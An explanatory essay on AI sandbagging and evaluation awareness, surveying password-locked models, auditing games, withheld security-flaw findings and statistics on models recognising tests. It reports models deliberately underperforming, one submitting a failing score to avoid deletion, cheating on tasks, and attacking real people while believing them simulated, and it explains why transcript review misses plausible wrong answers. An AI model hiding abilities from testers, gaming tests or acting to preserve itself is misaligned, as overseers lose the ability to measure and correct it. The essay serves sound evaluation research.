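A company's restrictions can also make a model seem to be hiding its abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters detect certain subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps pass the request to the older Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, scores far higher. A user who missed the notice that a weaker model had answered might think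 Fable 5 was bad at security or was concealing its skill.

### Who would be misled

The table compares what users and testers would see in three cases.

| The model | What users would see | What testers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Underperforms only when it recognises a test | Its usual ability | A weaker model |
| Underperforms everywhere on certain subjects | Poor work on those subjects and normal work on others | The same |
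| Does not underperform | As much ability as their prompts and tools bring out | The same, or more if they elicit it carefully |

If a model underperforms only in tests, ordinary use could reveal more than an evaluation. Suppose an old model solves 60% of a set of tasks, and its successor can solve 80% but deliberately solves only 60% whenever it recognises a test. Users would correctly report a large improvement that benchmarks did not show.

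Users would have this advantage only if the model could tell their work from a test, and many vibe tests look more like tests than like work. A model that recognised a riddle or a request to draw a pelican on a bicycle as a test might underperform for the user as well. Someone who gave it a real project would get a better picture of its abilities.

Models also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing that it was in a test did not make it hold back. But a model that hides its abilities in tests would also hide them from a customer if it mistook the customer's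 work for a test.

If a model underperforms on certain subjects in every setting, users and testers will both miss its ability in those subjects. Their agreement would be falsely reassuring, because each group would seem to confirm the other's findings.

### Models trained to withhold an ability

To test whether elicitation can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model they know has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They measured each model's full ability with the password, then tried to recover it by further training without the password.

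On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also recover hidden performance on other kinds.

Further training worked less well without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model became better than that model but often remained far below its own full ability. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Testers could face both problems with a model that is better than any human at some task, because nobody could write good examples for it.

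In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested whether people could identify the models that were holding back. They adapted the password method used earlier by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test, and the other team had to find those two.

The testers first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only one model fit for release, and it was one of the two sandbaggers.

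That model's wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, it answered eight instead of 11. With the password, it counted correctly. A user who saw only the wrong answer would probably have taken it for a careless mistake.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer from the same test restored its full performance. The testers ran out of time to try this on one of the two, and the researchers confirmed it only afterwards. Examples from other tests did not work. The same training sometimes improved the honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

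Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than proving that it was there. Removing it may be enough for a company that wants to know how dangerous its model could be, since the company can train the model on good examples and measure the result. Users rarely train models, so they have to use prompting, which Taylor and colleagues found unreliable.

Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and only one team tested them, so the experiment can't show how often such testing would fail. Taylor and colleagues also warned that a model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, because it might reason about its plan, or harder, because it might resist attempts to draw out its abilities.

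*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to search code for security flaws, report those that a weaker model would also find and withhold the rest. Before this training, the model found about 98% of the easy flaws in the test set and 71% of the hard ones, compared with 91% and 8% for the weaker model. Earlier models of this kind had mostly revealed what they were hiding after persistent prompting or a little further training. This one resisted ten rounds of prompting and some kinds of further training, though not all. Its private reasoning showed that it could still find hard flaws that it did not report.

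A programmer using such a model would see it find the flaws that were easy to confirm, and might come to trust it. A security company might conclude, as ZeroPath did in 2025, that new models had stopped getting better at its work. Nothing suggests that sandbagging caused ZeroPath's results, but its private benchmark could not have ruled that out.

These studies show what elicitation can recover when a model is withholding abilities, but not how likely a model is to start withholding them without being trained to.

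### How often models recognise tests

To sandbag only in tests, a model must be able to recognise them. There is strong evidence that leading models can do this, an ability called evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor measure of how often it recognises one.

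Researchers also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By November 2026, Anthropic was using a 1-to-10 scale on which 6 or higher meant that awareness of a test seemed connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

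Such percentages depend heavily on the method. Anthropic compared three ways of measuring awareness in Mythos 5 and found that they agreed only weakly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

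Some of this awareness comes from unrealistic tests. AISI built a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. With this tool, models much less often considered that they might be in a test than they did with the standard version of Petri, Anthropic's testing software. Greater realism may not solve the whole problem, because Anthropic found that awareness was higher in more suspicious scenarios, and some dangerous situations would look suspicious even if they were real.

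Most of these figures come from tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive someone or help with a crime. Capability benchmarks are often much easier to recognise, since a list of hard mathematics questions is obviously an exam. But companies train models by rewarding correct answers to such questions, so recognising an exam could just as well make a model try harder.

### Whether recognising a test lowers the score

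Showing that evaluation awareness distorts a capability score requires evidence that it lowered the score. Researchers have produced this effect in artificial situations. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which leading models underperformed when their prompts led them to believe that a high score would result in shutdown or the removal of their abilities. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

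A model may state that it intends to underperform and still do well. On coding tasks in the 2026 study, models reasoned that they should do badly and then wrote correct code. The researchers suggested that code is harder to get subtly wrong on purpose because it has to run. Anyone who counted those statements as sandbagging would have overestimated its effect on the scores.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, drew on research on more than 30 leading systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

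To check Mythos 5 for sandbagging, Anthropic had an earlier model grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher reviewed the nine that looked most suspicious. In six, a version of the model with its usual safeguards trained away considered whether to refuse, then made a full effort. In two, the same version reasoned that it should not try too hard at part of a dangerous biology task. In the last, the model decided not to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic concluded that the final model showed no concerning sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of that model's use inside the company also found none.

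These checks are useful but not conclusive. Reading transcripts failed badly in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, where the sandbagging models gave plausible wrong answers without explaining why. Transcripts are more informative when a model reasons openly about its actions, as Mythos 5 did in the nine transcripts Anthropic reviewed. A model that sandbagged without such reasoning might have gone undetected.

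Anthropic also tried suppressing the internal activity associated with Mythos 5's awareness of being tested. In 200 scenarios, one of three methods clearly made the model mention tests less often and behave worse, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Awareness of being tested had therefore probably made the model behave better. Anthropic did not report any effect on capability scores.

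peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect with a simpler method. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

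The result concerns conduct, which can affect a score. If cheating earns extra points, a model that stops cheating when it recognises a test will score lower without hiding any ability. Users who then saw the model finish more tasks might think the test had underestimated its ability, when the model was only taking shortcuts they had not noticed.

For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% figure suggests that awareness often influenced some choice, but that choice could have been to work more carefully, refuse a request or do something else.

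### What a user's surprise would show

When a model succeeds at a task that tests suggested it couldn't do, a user might suspect that it had been hiding the ability. If the user has checked the result, the success is good evidence that the model can do the task and that the tests missed this, but much weaker evidence of why they missed it.

Poor elicitation is usually a more likely explanation than deliberate hiding. The testers may have used a worse harness or a lower token limit, or never tried that kind of task. The user may also have been holding the previous model back. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Fable 5 the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5. It also passes on advice that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable. A user who deleted their old instructions might find the model much more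 capable when only the prompt had changed.

Other surprises come from low expectations, a changed setting or luck. A model may also have found a published solution or cheated in a way that the user missed. With so many alternatives, one surprise should hardly change anyone's mind about sandbagging. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a model sandbags in tests. If it does, the user has an 80% chance of seeing a surprising success, and if it doesn't, the other explanations still give a 20% chance. After one such success, the probability that the model sandbags is

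(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.039,

or about 4%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result will be similar whenever surprises are common for other reasons.

A tester could learn much more from a direct comparison, giving the model the same tasks with the same tools and settings, sometimes presented as a test and sometimes as ordinary work. If the model succeeded on 60% of the ordinary versions and 20% of the test versions, about 20 tries of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The tester would then have to read the answers to check that refusals or shortcuts did not explain the difference.

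This comparison would not catch a model that underperformed on the subject everywhere, because it would do equally badly on both versions. Users would have no surprising successes to report either, so their silence would not show that the model lacked the ability.
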